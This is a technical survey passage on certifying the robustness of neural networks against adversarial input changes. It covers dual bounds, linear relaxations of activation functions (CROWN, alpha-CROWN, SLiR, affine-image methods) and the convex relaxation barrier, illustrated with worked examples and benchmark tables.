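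### Dual layers and the backward pass

A program can also read good multipliers off the network without any search. Wong and Kolter showed how to do this for plain ReLU networks, and Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, turned the method into a kit of parts for general architectures. Each operation in the network gets a dual layer, a rule that takes the coefficients on the operation's outputs and returns coefficients on its inputs, along with an upper bound on the conjugate. Starting from c at the output and applying the rules in reverse order produces all the multipliers and the bound in one pass. (Their multipliers have the opposite sign to those used here.)

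For a linear layer, the rule is exact. If the outputs Wx + b have the coefficients μ, then

μ·(Wx + b) = (Wᵀμ)·x + μ·b,

so the rule returns Wᵀμ and adds μ·b to the bound. In terms of conjugates, the supremum of s·x − μ·(Wx + b) over all x is −μ·b if s = Wᵀμ and +∞ for any other s. Only one choice of s is useful, and it loses nothing.

For an unstable ReLU with the coefficient λ on its output, the rule returns

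μ = λu/(u − l).

With this μ, the values at the two ends of the interval, −μl and (λ − μ)u, both equal −λlu/(u − l). The neuron therefore contributes the smaller of this number and 0, which is 0 if λ is positive. If λ is negative, the neuron lowers the bound by |λ| times −lu/(u − l), the largest gap in its triangle relaxation. A neuron that is always active has μ = λ, one that is always inactive has μ = 0, and both contribute 0.

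In the running example, the output coefficients are 2 and −1 and the factors u/(u − l) are 0.5 and 0.75, so the rules give μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = −0.75. The constants sum to 0.225, the first neuron contributes 0, the second contributes −0.375, and the input term is −|1 − 0.75| = −0.25. The resulting bound is −0.4, which is better than the interval arithmetic bound but 0.25 below the best dual bound. The conjugates are exact at these multipliers, so the entire gap comes from choosing μ₁ = 1 instead of 0.75.

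The pass closely resembles backpropagation, except that an unstable ReLU multiplies the incoming coefficient by u/(u − l) instead of by 0 or 1. As with automatic differentiation, software can assemble the dual of a whole network from rules for its parts.

Skip connections, which pass a value directly to a later layer, fit the same scheme. When a value feeds several operations, its coefficient is the sum of the coefficients they return. In a residual block that computes x + F(x), the coefficient on x is the coefficient on the block's output plus the one returned by the dual layers of F. Similarly, the input in the running example feeds both neurons, so its coefficient is μ₁ + μ₂.

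Batch normalisation rescales and shifts the values in a layer, so once training has fixed its constants, it is an affine map with an exact dual layer. But Wong and colleagues found that it made their bounds worse, because it centres the pre-activations near zero, where ReLUs are unstable.

One pass bounds only one quantity, but the method also needs bounds on every pre-activation, and in the worst case the computation for all of them grows with the square of the number of hidden units. Much of this computation is for the norms ‖w‖₁. Wong and colleagues estimate these by sending a few random vectors through the dual network and taking the median absolute value of the outputs, which makes the computation linear in the number of hidden units. The estimates hold only with high probability, so they suit training better than proof. With this and other changes, the provable upper limit on the error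 rate under attack fell from 5.8% to 3.1% for handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.1, and from 80% to 36.4% for the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset with changes of up to 2/255.

### Why the dual is no tighter than the neuron envelopes

The dual keeps the true activation functions, whereas the layer-by-layer program replaces them with envelopes. One might therefore expect the dual to give better bounds. It does not, and the running example shows why. Compare the Lagrangian at two points with x = 0 and z₁ = 0:

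- at z₂ = −0.5 it equals 0.6 + μ₂;
- at z₂ = 1.5 it equals −0.9 − μ₂.

The two values average −0.15 for all multipliers. The minimum of the Lagrangian cannot exceed this average, so no dual bound is higher than −0.15.

No single input gives both z₂ = −0.5 and z₂ = 1.5, and neither value satisfies z₂ = x + 0.5 at x = 0, but their average, 0.5, does. The penalty from a multiplier is proportional to the violation, so a positive and a negative violation can cancel. The second neuron's outputs at these two values average 0.75, the value the linear program assigned to y₂ at x = 0.

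The general argument uses the indicator function of a set, which is 0 on the set and +∞ elsewhere. Let S be the graph of a neuron's activation over [l, u], and let H be its closed convex hull. The conjugate of the indicator of S at (s, t) is the supremum of sz + ty over all (z, y) in S. Every point of H is a weighted average of points of S or a limit of such averages, so the supremum over H is the same. The indicators of S and H therefore have the same conjugate, and so the same biconjugate. The indicator of H is closed and convex, so it equals this biconjugate by the Fenchel–Moreau theorem.

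The dual depends on each neuron only through the minimum of the linear function λy − μz over the neuron's graph. Replacing the graph by its convex hull doesn't change this minimum, so q(μ) stays the same for every μ. After the replacement, q(μ) is a dual bound for the layer-by-layer convex program, so by weak duality it never exceeds that program's minimum. Replacing a nonconvex input set, such as the one that allows at most k changed pixels, by its convex hull also leaves the dual bound unchanged.

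### Errors in the equations

It remains to show that the best dual bound reaches the minimum of the convex program. Suppose each layer's equation may be off by an error pₖ:

zₖ = Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ + pₖ.

Let v(p) be the smallest margin that the network variables can produce with the errors p, or +∞ if no values fit. This is the perturbation function, and v(0) is the true minimum margin. The terms that the multipliers add to the Lagrangian amount to −μ·p. Minimising first over the variables for a given p, and then over p, gives

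q(μ) = inf over p of v(p) − μ·p = −v*(μ).

The best dual bound is the supremum of −v*(μ) over all μ, which is v**(0), the biconjugate of the perturbation function at zero.

*Duality for Non-Convex Composite Functions via the Fenchel–Rockafellar Perturbation Framework* (Latorre, 2025) uses the same device for convex functions composed with nonlinear maps. The Lagrangian is again an infimum over perturbations, and setting the perturbation to zero proves weak duality.

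For the running example, keep the first equation exact and let z₂ = x + 0.5 + p. For p between −1 and 1, the best input is x = 0, and

v(0, p) = 0.6 for −1 ≤ p ≤ −0.5, and 0.1 − p for −0.5 ≤ p ≤ 1.

The function v is concave, and its value at p = 0 is the true minimum, 0.1. The chord from (−1, 0.6) to (1, −0.9) passes through −0.15 at p = 0, and its slope is −0.75, the best value of μ₂. The loss of 0.25 is the height of v above this chord at p = 0.

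The dual takes the biconjugate of v and evaluates it only at p = 0, where it can be lower than v. By contrast, taking the biconjugate of the margin as a function of the input would leave the margin's minimum unchanged.

Let v_H be the perturbation function of the convex program, in which hulls replace the graphs. It has the same conjugate as v because q is the same for both. It is convex because the program is convex, and closed because the input box and the hulls are closed and bounded. By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, v_H equals its own biconjugate, which is v**. At p = 0, the minimum of the convex program therefore equals the best dual bound of the original nonconvex problem.

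### The theorem and its conditions

Dvijotham and colleagues proved the equality for ReLU networks, and Salman and colleagues extended it to other activations. They showed that the dual of the nonconvex problem and the dual of the program with convex and concave envelopes give the same best bound if no two outputs of an activation layer depend on the same input and each activation is bounded on the box given by its pre-activation bounds. By a second theorem, this bound equals the minimum of the envelope program if the envelopes are Lipschitz (their slopes are bounded). Together the results cover ReLU, step, sigmoid, tanh and polynomial activations, and max-pooling over windows that do not overlap.

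If two outputs share an input, the nonconvex dual can be strictly better than separate envelopes. Suppose we describe the two-neuron network as one activation layer with the single input z = x and the outputs max(0, z) and max(0, z + 0.5). The only multiplier now prices z = x. Setting it to zero leaves the minimum of

0.6 + 2·max(0, z) − max(0, z + 0.5)

over [−1, 1], which is the exact answer, 0.1. Separate envelopes for the two outputs still give −0.15. The argument about hulls remains correct, but the hull is now that of a curve in three dimensions, and separate bounds on the two outputs do not describe it. This approach is practical only when a verifier can minimise the combined function. Treating a whole network as one piece would make the dual exact but leave the original problem inside it.

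Without the boxes, the dual bound can be −∞. Suppose z₂ can be any real number. Then −max(0, z₂) − μ₂z₂ stays bounded below as z₂ → −∞ only if μ₂ ≥ 0, and as z₂ → +∞ only if μ₂ ≤ −1. No multiplier satisfies both conditions, so every dual bound is −∞. The envelope program also gives no finite bound, because no concave function lies above the ReLU on the whole line.

For closed hulls on bounded boxes, the argument with v_H gives the equality without the Lipschitz condition, but there may then be no multipliers that attain the best bound. This happens with the activation √z on [0, 1], the margin 0.1 − √z, and a neuron with zero weight and bias, so that z = 0 for every input. The true minimum is 0.1. With the multiplier −M, where M ≥ ½, the dual bound is the minimum of 0.1 − √z + Mz over [0, 1], which is 0.1 − 1/(4M). The bounds approach 0.1 as M grows but never reach it, because the perturbation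 function 0.1 − √p is infinitely steep at p = 0.

Textbook proofs of this kind of equality often assume Slater's condition, which requires a feasible point that satisfies the nonlinear inequalities strictly. Salman and colleagues avoid this assumption because it can fail in ordinary networks, and instead bound how fast the program's minimum can change when the equations contain small errors. Slater's condition fails, for example, if a ReLU neuron has zero weights and bias −1, so that z = −1 always, and its pre-activation bounds are [−1, 1]. Both envelopes equal 0 at z = −1, so no output lies strictly between them. For ReLU networks, linear programming duality is enough to prove the equality.

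### How solvers choose the multipliers

Dvijotham and colleagues attach multipliers to the activation equations xₖ = σ(zₖ) as well as the affine ones, so their dual has two multipliers for most hidden neurons. They keep an interval for each xₖ, so the activation multipliers λₖ can vary freely instead of being fixed at Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁. The best bound is the same as with fixed λₖ, but the search has more variables.

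De Palma and colleagues use Lagrangian decomposition, which splits the problem into larger pieces. The first piece contains the input set and the first affine map, and each later piece contains one activation layer and the affine map after it. Neighbouring pieces have separate copies of the pre-activations zₖ they share, and the Lagrangian includes the difference between the copies, weighted by a multiplier ρₖ. With ρₖ = −μₖ, the resulting bound is the function q(μ) above, with one multiplier per hidden neuron.

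For ReLU networks, the decomposition's bound is provably at least as high as the one from Dvijotham and colleagues' dual at the same μ, because their dual has extra multipliers and minimises over a neuron's input and output separately, while the decomposition minimises over them jointly. For a ReLU neuron with input z in [−1, 1], a coefficient of 1 on its output y and a multiplier μ = 0.5 on its input, the decomposition minimises max(0, z) − 0.5z and gets 0. If the extra multiplier λ is 0, the other dual minimises y over [0, 1] and −0.5z over [−1, 1] separately and gets −0.5. Its optimiser has to find a good λ before the two bounds agree.

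Both groups use supergradient ascent, the counterpart of gradient ascent for concave functions with kinks. At the current multipliers, the solver finds the values that minimise the Lagrangian, computes how far they violate each equation, and moves the multipliers in the direction of those violations. In the running example, the backward pass gives the starting multipliers μ = (1, −0.75). The minimising values are x = −1, z₁ = 0 and either z₂ = −0.5 or z₂ = 1.5. If the solver picks z₂ = −0.5, the violations are x − z₁ = −1 and x + 0.5 − z₂ = 0. A step of length 0.25 then gives μ = (0.75, −0.75) and the best bound, −0.15. A step of length 1 would give μ = (0, −0.75) and a bound of −0.9, which is worse than the starting bound. The method therefore depends on a good schedule of step sizes.

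The second solver of De Palma and colleagues adds a quadratic penalty for differences between the copies. The penalty couples the pieces again, so the solver improves them one at a time with the Frank–Wolfe method. This method minimises a linear approximation of the objective over one piece, then moves part of the way towards the minimiser. The best step length has a simple formula. The solver uses the penalty only to choose multipliers and computes the final bound from q, so solving the penalised problem inaccurately can loosen the bound but cannot make it invalid.

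Fast verifiers that pass a single pair of lines per neuron through the network provide good starting multipliers. Salman and colleagues show that these methods evaluate the dual at one point, determined by a backward pass. For an unstable ReLU with a positive coefficient λ, the pass can use μ = αλ for any α between 0 and 1, and Wong and Kolter fix α = u/(u − l). In the running example, their choice is α = 0.5 for the first neuron, but the same pass with α = 0.375 gives μ₁ = 0.75 and the best dual bound, −0.15.

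## Bounding each neuron by a single line

The backward pass through the dual needs no solver, and its bound depends on one free number per unstable neuron. The same computation is simpler to describe without multipliers. Each neuron gets one line below its activation function and one above it. Substituting these lines backwards through the network gives an affine function of the input that lies below the margin, and the bound is the minimum of this function over the input box. Most fast verifiers work this way and differ mainly in how they choose the lines.

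### Substituting lines backwards

The substitution starts from the margin c·xₙ + d, in which every output of the last hidden layer has a known coefficient λ. It then repeats two steps for each layer k, from the last to the first:

- Replace each neuron's output by a line in its pre-activation. Use the lower line if λ is positive and the upper line if λ is negative.
- Replace zₖ by Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ and collect the terms, which gives the coefficients for layer k − 1.

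The sign rule is needed because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The last substitution leaves an expression that depends only on the input, w·x₀ + β. On a box with centre x̄ and radius ε, its minimum is w·x̄ + β − ε‖w‖₁.

Using one line per side keeps the expression small. The ReLU's lower envelope consists of two lines, 0 and z, and trying both would double the number of combinations at every unstable neuron with a positive coefficient. Lines also keep the expression affine however deep the network is. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) allows parabolas as well, but substituting an affine expression into a square produces products of different neurons in the previous layer, and the resulting quadratic function is nonconvex unless one chooses the parabolas carefully.

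The same substitution also gives the pre-activation bounds l and u, layer by layer. In a network with m layers of n neurons, the total number of operations grows as m²n³, and almost all of them are in matrix multiplications. Zhang and colleagues' verifier, CROWN, handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

Once the lines are fixed, the substitution gives the exact minimum of the linear program that has these two inequalities for each neuron, as long as the pre-activation bounds come from the same lines. This is because a feasible point attains the bound. The point comes from running the network forward from the input that minimises w·x₀ + β, with each neuron's output placed on the line that the substitution used for it. Every pre-activation then stays between its l and u, where the lower line is below the upper one, so the point is feasible.

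### The intercept is a conjugate

A line has a slope and an intercept, but only the slope is a real choice. The highest line of slope m below σ on [l, u] is

m·z − σ*(m),

by the definition of the Fenchel conjugate. The lowest line of slope m above σ is m·z + (−σ)*(−m), because (−σ)*(−m) is the largest value of σ(z) − m·z. The convex envelope is the supremum of all the lower lines, so a verifier that keeps one line keeps one member of the family that makes up the envelope.

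For an unstable ReLU, σ*(m) = 0 for every slope m from 0 to 1, so the lower lines are m·z. Lines with other slopes lie below one of these on the whole interval. The concave envelope is a single chord, so the upper line is fixed and the only free slope for each unstable ReLU is that of its lower line.

A single line touches the envelope in some places and lies below it elsewhere. This gap need not weaken the final bound, which depends only on how close the lines are to the envelope at the relaxed minimum. In the dual, choosing the slope m amounts to choosing the multiplier μ = λm.

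In the two-neuron network, the margin is 0.6 + 2y₁ − y₂. The output y₂ has a negative coefficient, so its upper line, the chord 0.75(x + 1), replaces it. The output y₁ has a positive coefficient, so a lower line ax with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 replaces it. The margin is therefore at least

0.6 + 2ax − 0.75(x + 1) = −0.15 + (2a − 0.75)x,

and the minimum of this line over [−1, 1] is

−0.15 − |2a − 0.75|.

| Lower slope a | Final line | Bound |
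|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 − 0.75x | −0.90 |
| 0.375 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 + 0.25x | −0.40 |
| 1 | −0.15 + 1.25x | −1.40 |

At a = 0.375, the slopes of the two neurons cancel, and one line gives the same bound as the linear program. At a = 1, the bound is worse than the −0.9 from interval arithmetic.

### Parallel lines and smallest areas

The simplest rule gives the lower line the same slope as the chord, a = u/(u − l). A neuron's output then equals a·z plus an error between 0 and −lu/(u − l), so the upper and lower bounds on any later quantity have the same coefficients, and one backward pass computes both. Fast-Lin, a 2018 verifier for ReLU networks, uses this rule, as does DeepZ. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues extended DeepZ to sigmoid and tanh and made it sound for floating-point arithmetic. In the running example, the rule gives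 a = 0.5 and the bound −0.40.

CROWN drops the requirement that the lines be parallel and minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For the slope a this area is

(a·l² + (1 − a)·u²)/2.

The expression is linear in a, so its minimum is at an end of the range, at a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and at a = 0 otherwise. DeepPoly, introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), also minimises an area.

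In the running example, l = −1 and u = 1, so this rule leaves every slope tied with an area of 0.5, even though the bounds range from −1.40 to −0.15. Zhang and colleagues break ties with a = 1, which gives the worst bound here. The area depends only on the neuron's own interval, but the best slope also depends on what the other neurons contribute.

On larger networks the area rule still does better than parallel lines. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest perturbation for which each method could prove that an image keeps its class, averaged over 100 test images with random rival classes. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the area rule raised the provable change per pixel from 0.00134 to 0.00169, an increase of 26%. For a four-layer network on handwritten digits, it raised it from 0.00823 to 0.00997, an increase of 21%. CROWN, which uses the area rule, took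 about twice as long as Fast-Lin, which uses parallel lines.

For sigmoid and tanh with l < 0 < u, CROWN extends the straight part of each envelope across the whole interval. For tanh on [−1, 2], the upper line is −0.762 + 0.816(z + 1). It matches the envelope up to z = 0.458, but reaches 1.69 at z = 2, where tanh is 0.96. A flatter tangent would be tighter at z = 2 but looser at z = −1.

### Searching for the slopes

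Since every slope from 0 to 1 is valid for an unstable ReLU, a program can start with slopes from any rule and improve them by gradient ascent on the final bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues use this method, called α-CROWN, in *Fast and Complete* (2020). The backward substitution consists of differentiable operations, so standard machine-learning software can compute the gradient. After each step, the program resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearer endpoint. Gradient ascent may not find the best slopes, because slopes in different layers multiply each other and the bound is not a concave function of them. Stopping early still gives a valid bound, though it may be looser.

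In the running example, the gradient at a = 0.5 is −2, so one step with a step size of 0.0625 reaches a = 0.375. A larger step size overshoots this point, and the gradient changes sign.

With the pre-activation bounds fixed, the best slopes give the same value as the linear program with triangles, a result Xu and colleagues take from the duality results of Salman and colleagues. The equality can fail if a verifier imposes limits on a pre-activation that do not follow from the earlier layers. Suppose it assumes z₁ ≥ 0 in the running example, so that y₁ = x, and leaves the other neuron's chord unchanged. The linear program minimises −0.15 + 1.25x over x ≥ 0 and gets −0.15. Plain substitution minimises the same expression over all of [−1, 1] and gets −1.40, because the assumption makes the neuron linear but does not restrict the input. Verifiers make such assumptions when they split a problem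 into cases, and β-CROWN, a successor of α-CROWN, adds a multiplier for each one.

The search can also give a tighter bound than a linear program. A linear program must build its triangles from fixed numbers l and u, because making them variables would put products and quotients of variables into the chords, and the problem would no longer be linear. In α-CROWN, backward substitution computes l and u, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers, and the gradient of the final bound includes this dependence. Better slopes in an early layer narrow the intervals in later ones, which shrinks the triangles there.

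The deeper version of the running example shows the effect. It feeds v = g(x) into two more neurons, p = max(0, v) and q = max(0, 1.2 − v), and its margin is 1.3 − p − q, which equals 0.1 for every input. The table compares four bounds. "Parallel" means lower slopes of 0.5 and 0.75 for the neurons in the first layer, and "optimised" means 0.375 and 1.

| First-layer slopes behind the range of v | Range of v | Final step | Bound on the margin |
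|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | [−0.40, 1.475] | substitution | −0.300 |
| Parallel | [−0.40, 1.475] | linear program | −0.283 |
| Optimised | [−0.15, 1.1] | substitution | −0.050 |
| Optimised | [−0.15, 1.1] | linear program | −0.050 |

Solving the last step exactly improves the bound by 0.017, while using better first-layer slopes improves it by 0.25. Over the narrower range, q is always active, so only p still needs a chord.

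Xu and colleagues observed the same order on a real network. The linear program built on unoptimised intermediate bounds was much tighter than the initial substitution, but gradient search soon produced a tighter bound than that program. A new linear program built on the optimised intermediate bounds was slightly tighter still. No choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than a program that also computes every intermediate bound by linear programming, since each bound from α-CROWN is a dual bound for the corresponding linear program. However, on a graphics processor, the search is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a single linear program.

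Speed matters most when a verifier needs thousands of bounds. Xu and colleagues put α-CROWN inside a branch-and-bound verifier and compared it with BaBSR, which uses linear programs and much the same rule for choosing splits. On the deepest of three CIFAR-10 networks, the average time per property fell from 2,855 to 82 seconds, and the share of properties that reached the one-hour limit fell from 54% to 1.6%. Part of the gain comes from bounding hundreds of cases at once on a GPU, which linear programming solvers cannot do.

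### Slopes for any activation function

Searching for the best slope is easy for the ReLU because every useful slope has an intercept of zero. For other activations, each new slope needs a new intercept, and a wrong one makes the bound unsound. Researchers have therefore derived families of lines by hand for each function, or split the function into simpler parts and bounded those separately.

SLiR (Shifting-based Linear Relaxations), the 2026 method of Kern and colleagues, uses the same procedure for every activation function. It fixes a slope m and computes the largest and smallest values of f(x) − m·x on [l, u], which become the intercepts of the upper and lower lines. In terms of conjugates, these intercepts are (−f)*(−m) and −f*(m), although Kern and colleagues describe the procedure as shifting a line until it clears the graph. Any slope gives a valid line, so the gradient search over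 slopes cannot make the bound unsound.

For many functions, a formula gives the intercept, because the extreme values of f(x) − m·x can occur only at l, at u, at a kink, or at a point where f′(x) = m. For the exponential linear unit, which is x for positive x and eˣ − 1 otherwise, the only candidates inside the interval are 0 and log m. The sine also requires checking only a few points, although its derivative equals m infinitely often. Successive peaks of sin x − m·x are 2π apart, and each is 2πm lower than the one before, so for positive m the first peak in the interval is the highest.

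GELU and Mish, x·tanh(log(1 + eˣ)), have no such formula. SLiR encloses these functions between piecewise linear bounds, using the Lipschitz search described earlier to set the safety margin. It does this once, before the gradient search begins, because repeating the Lipschitz search for every neuron and slope would take too long. To keep the number of pieces small, it makes each segment as long as possible without exceeding an error of about 10⁻⁴. Finding an intercept then takes one evaluation per segment. When maximising, SLiR evaluates the left end if the segment's slope is at most m, and the right end otherwise.

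Kern and colleagues also tighten the Lipschitz search. If the slopes of f are at most L in absolute value, the usual argument bounds the slopes of f(x) − γx by L + |γ| in both directions. They instead draw the V for f and then subtract γx from it. With L = 1 and γ = 0.5, the arms of the V have slopes −1.5 and 0.5 instead of −1.5 and 1.5, so the V is shallower and the bound is higher.

Every slope gives a valid bound, but many give a looser bound than necessary. An upper line steeper than every part of the concave envelope can touch the envelope only at the left end of the interval. Rotating it about that point to the envelope's steepest slope keeps it valid and lowers it everywhere else. The same argument applies to lines that are too flat, and to lower lines. SLiR therefore restricts each slope to the range that occurs in the corresponding envelope. For tanh on [−1, 2], this range is 0.071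 to 0.816 for the upper line and 0.420 to 0.582 for the lower one. SLiR searches over an unrestricted parameter and uses a sigmoid to map it into the range.

These restrictions contributed more than the refined Lipschitz search. Across six networks for handwritten digits, full SLiR proved 360 properties. It proved 356 with the standard Lipschitz search, 346 without the sigmoid mapping, and 340 when slopes were limited only by the smallest and largest derivative.

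The main experiment used twelve convolutional networks, one for each of six activations on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10. Each property said that an image keeps its class when every pixel changes by up to 8/255 on MNIST or 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Kern and colleagues took 100 images per network, skipped those that the network already misclassified, and gave SLiR 20 gradient steps per output bound. An attack supplied an upper limit on how many properties could be true. The MNIST results, after slope optimisation where the method supports it, were:

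| Activation | No attack found | α-CROWN | Example-guided | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arctan(x)² − x | 88 | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| LiSHT, x·tanh x | 95 | 9 | 11 | 86 |
| LogLog, 1 − exp(−eˣ) | 85 | failed | unsupported | 32 |
| Mish | 92 | 6 | 28 | 66 |
| Swish | 86 | 47 | 74 | 76 |

The example-guided method precomputes lines for a range of intervals and does not optimise them. The advertised gain of up to 7.8 times matches the LiSHT result, 86 properties against 11. Gains this large occur where the competing tools have only loose lines, and they are small where good lines already exist. SOL and LinSyn, two earlier methods that support Swish, come within a few properties of SLiR on GELU and equal it on Swish. On separate networks, the version of SLiR with exact formulas proved 33 properties for sigmoid and 21 for tanh, while α-CROWN proved 33 and 20.

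Most of SLiR's advantage comes from its initial lines, which minimise the area between the upper and lower line. Before any slope search, they prove 81 of the 86 LiSHT properties and 72 of the 75 GELU properties. The slope search for the other three GELU properties raised the total running time from 647 to 5,794 seconds. On CIFAR-10, SLiR proved at most 28 properties for any activation and none for LiSHT, although the attack failed on 56 LiSHT images.

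### Lines that hold on a smaller set

A layer's lines must together be valid on the whole box of pre-activation bounds. This requirement is stricter than necessary when an attacker may change the image by at most a given Euclidean distance, because the input set is then a ball, which the first layer's affine map turns into an ellipsoid, usually tilted.

The affine-image method of Chiu and colleagues changes both the set on which the lines must hold and the choice of slopes. It keeps the image of the ball under the affine map as part of the domain, along with the box and an axis-aligned ellipsoid. It bounds the weighted sum of a whole layer's outputs, c·ReLU(z), from below by one affine function s·z + h, with slope vector s, and passes this function backwards as before.

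The best h is again minus the conjugate of c·ReLU(z), taken over the chosen domain and evaluated at s. A smaller domain therefore allows a higher function, as the segment z₂ = z₁ + 0.5 did in the running example. For a large layer, computing the conjugate exactly would amount to exactly verifying a network with one hidden layer, so Chiu and colleagues compute an upper estimate instead. This keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.

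Their estimate requires a number at least as large as every eigenvalue of the matrix DWᵀΛWD, where D contains the radii of the input set and Λ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers. The earlier SDP-CROWN takes the largest factor by which WD can stretch a vector, squares it, and multiplies the result by the largest multiplier. The new method applies an adjustable rescaling to the matrix, adds up the absolute values in each row, and takes the largest sum. Suppose D is the identity, W has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the multipliers are 0.01 and 1. Then DWᵀΛWD is the identity, so its largest eigenvalue and largest row sum are both 1, while SDP-CROWN gives 10² × 1 = 100. In convolutional layers, most entries of the matrix are zero, and a graphics processor can compute the row sums without storing the full matrix.

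SDP-CROWN also takes its slopes from α-CROWN. For a neuron with a negative coefficient, this is the chord's slope, even if the smaller domain excludes the chord's ends and a different slope would give a tighter line. Chiu and colleagues instead optimise all the slopes freely.

The table shows verified accuracy without branch and bound for five networks whose training did not limit how strongly they amplify input changes. Verified accuracy is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the class.

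| Network and Euclidean radius | Upper limit from attacks | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training, 0.15 | 98 | 3 | 42 | 69 |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5 | 0 | 33 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training, 8/255 | 75.5 | 5 | 34.5 | 51.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 39.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 |

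The gains over SDP-CROWN were 17 to 57.5 percentage points, even though these runs applied the affine-image constraint only to the first layer. The average time per image was 4 to 25 seconds, compared with 7 to 8 seconds for SDP-CROWN. On nine networks trained to amplify changes only weakly, where SDP-CROWN's ellipsoids are already nearly tight, the gains were 2 to 11.5 points. Chiu and colleagues also derive a version for other input sets, including boxes, but all these comparisons use Euclidean balls.

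## How far neuron-by-neuron bounds fall short

Almost all the methods so far relax each neuron separately. Such methods cannot give a tighter lower bound than the layer-by-layer convex program with every pre-activation bound computed by linear programming. This limit follows from the equality theorem of Salman and colleagues. For the two-neuron network, it is −0.15, while the true minimum is 0.1. Experiments show how much such gaps matter on trained networks, and several theorems show that relaxing neurons jointly cannot always close them.

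### Measuring the gap

The true minimum margin of a trained network is usually unknown, so researchers compare a verifier's bound with the result of an attack or of an exact solver, which may run out of time. One common measure is the robust error, the percentage of test images that the network already misclassifies or would misclassify after some allowed change. An attack gives a lower limit on the robust error because every image on which it succeeds counts towards it, and a verifier gives an upper limit because any image without a proof might count too.

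The other measure is the largest change per pixel that the network tolerates on a single image. A verifier finds the largest radius ε at which it can prove the property, and an attack finds the smallest radius at which it can find a counterexample. The true threshold lies between the two. A wide gap can result from a loose bound or a weak attack, and only an exact solver can determine which.

### The 2019 experiments

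Salman and colleagues investigated whether better neuron-wise relaxations were worth pursuing. They computed the best one exactly on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took around 100 million small jobs and more than 22 CPU-years. They compared it with the fast backward pass of Wong and Kolter and with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the image a small step towards a lower margin and then returns it to the input box. On MNIST they also ran an exact solver, which gives each unstable ReLU a variable that must be either 0 (inactive) or 1 (active).

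The table shows the robust error in per cent for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons (MLP-B). Adversarial training uses images altered by an attack, and certified training optimises Wong and Kolter's bound.

| Training | ε | Error without changes | Attack | Exact solver | Best relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
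| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53 | 4.17 | 4.18 to 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.09 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| Certified | 0.3 | 39.22 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

The exact solver has a range in three rows because it did not decide every image within its 3,600-second limit. For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the true robust error is between 16.25% and 34.37%. The best relaxation therefore overestimates the true error by at least 27 percentage points (if that error is 34.37%) and at most 45 (if it is 16.25%). Using the attack's 15.86% as the true error would probably overstate the gap.

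The best relaxation removes only 18% to 26% of the fast relaxation's excess error on this network, whatever the true value is. Without splitting the problem into cases, α-CROWN cannot produce a tighter bound than the best relaxation.

The second measure gave similar results on ten images from each dataset. For a small convolutional network with adversarial training on MNIST, the average provable radius was 0.073 with the fast relaxation and 0.086 with the best one, while the attack needed a radius of 0.155. Across the MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the provable one.

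These radii are fairly coarse. The search for the best relaxation's radius stopped at a tolerance of 5% of the fast relaxation's radius. For the certified version of the small network, the reported gain from 0.153 to 0.161 is exactly one step of that size.

On CIFAR-10, certified training did not consistently narrow the gap. For the small convolutional network, the median gap between the best relaxation and the attack was 43% of the attack's radius after certified training and 25% after adversarial training. The attack's average radius on the certified network was 0.157, five times the radius used in training. This comparison did not include an exact solver, so some of the 43% may come from the attack rather than the relaxation.

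Salman and colleagues concluded that neuron-wise methods face a "convex relaxation barrier", and papers from 2026 still describe it as a limit. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) adds joint bounds for a few selected neurons because of this barrier. *(DNN)^2* (2026) compares several verifiers with exact solutions on 100 ReLU networks and proposes a different kind of relaxation.

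When the input set is a Euclidean ball, part of the shortfall has a simple formula. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) considers −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) on the disc of radius 1 centred at zero. Neuron-wise bounds replace each ReLU with the chord 0.5(x + 1), which gives the lower bound −0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 1. Since max(0, x) − 0.5x equals |x|/2, and |x₁| + |x₂| is at most √2 on the disc, the constant can rise from −1 to about −0.71. This shrinks its magnitude by a factor of √2. For n ReLUs on a ball centred at zero, the factor is at most √n.

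### Why training changes the gap

The results for the certified MNIST networks are quite different from the others. At ε = 0.1, the best relaxation is within 2.8 points of the exact robust error, and the exact solver finished on every image. The network is also more robust than the adversarially trained one, with a robust error of 14.45% compared with at least 16.25%.

A likely reason is that certified training leaves fewer unstable neurons. A stable neuron adds no looseness to the relaxation and needs no 0/1 variable in the exact solver. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) uses the number of unstable neurons as an indicator of looseness. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, found that certified networks have sparser activations, meaning more of their neurons output zero.

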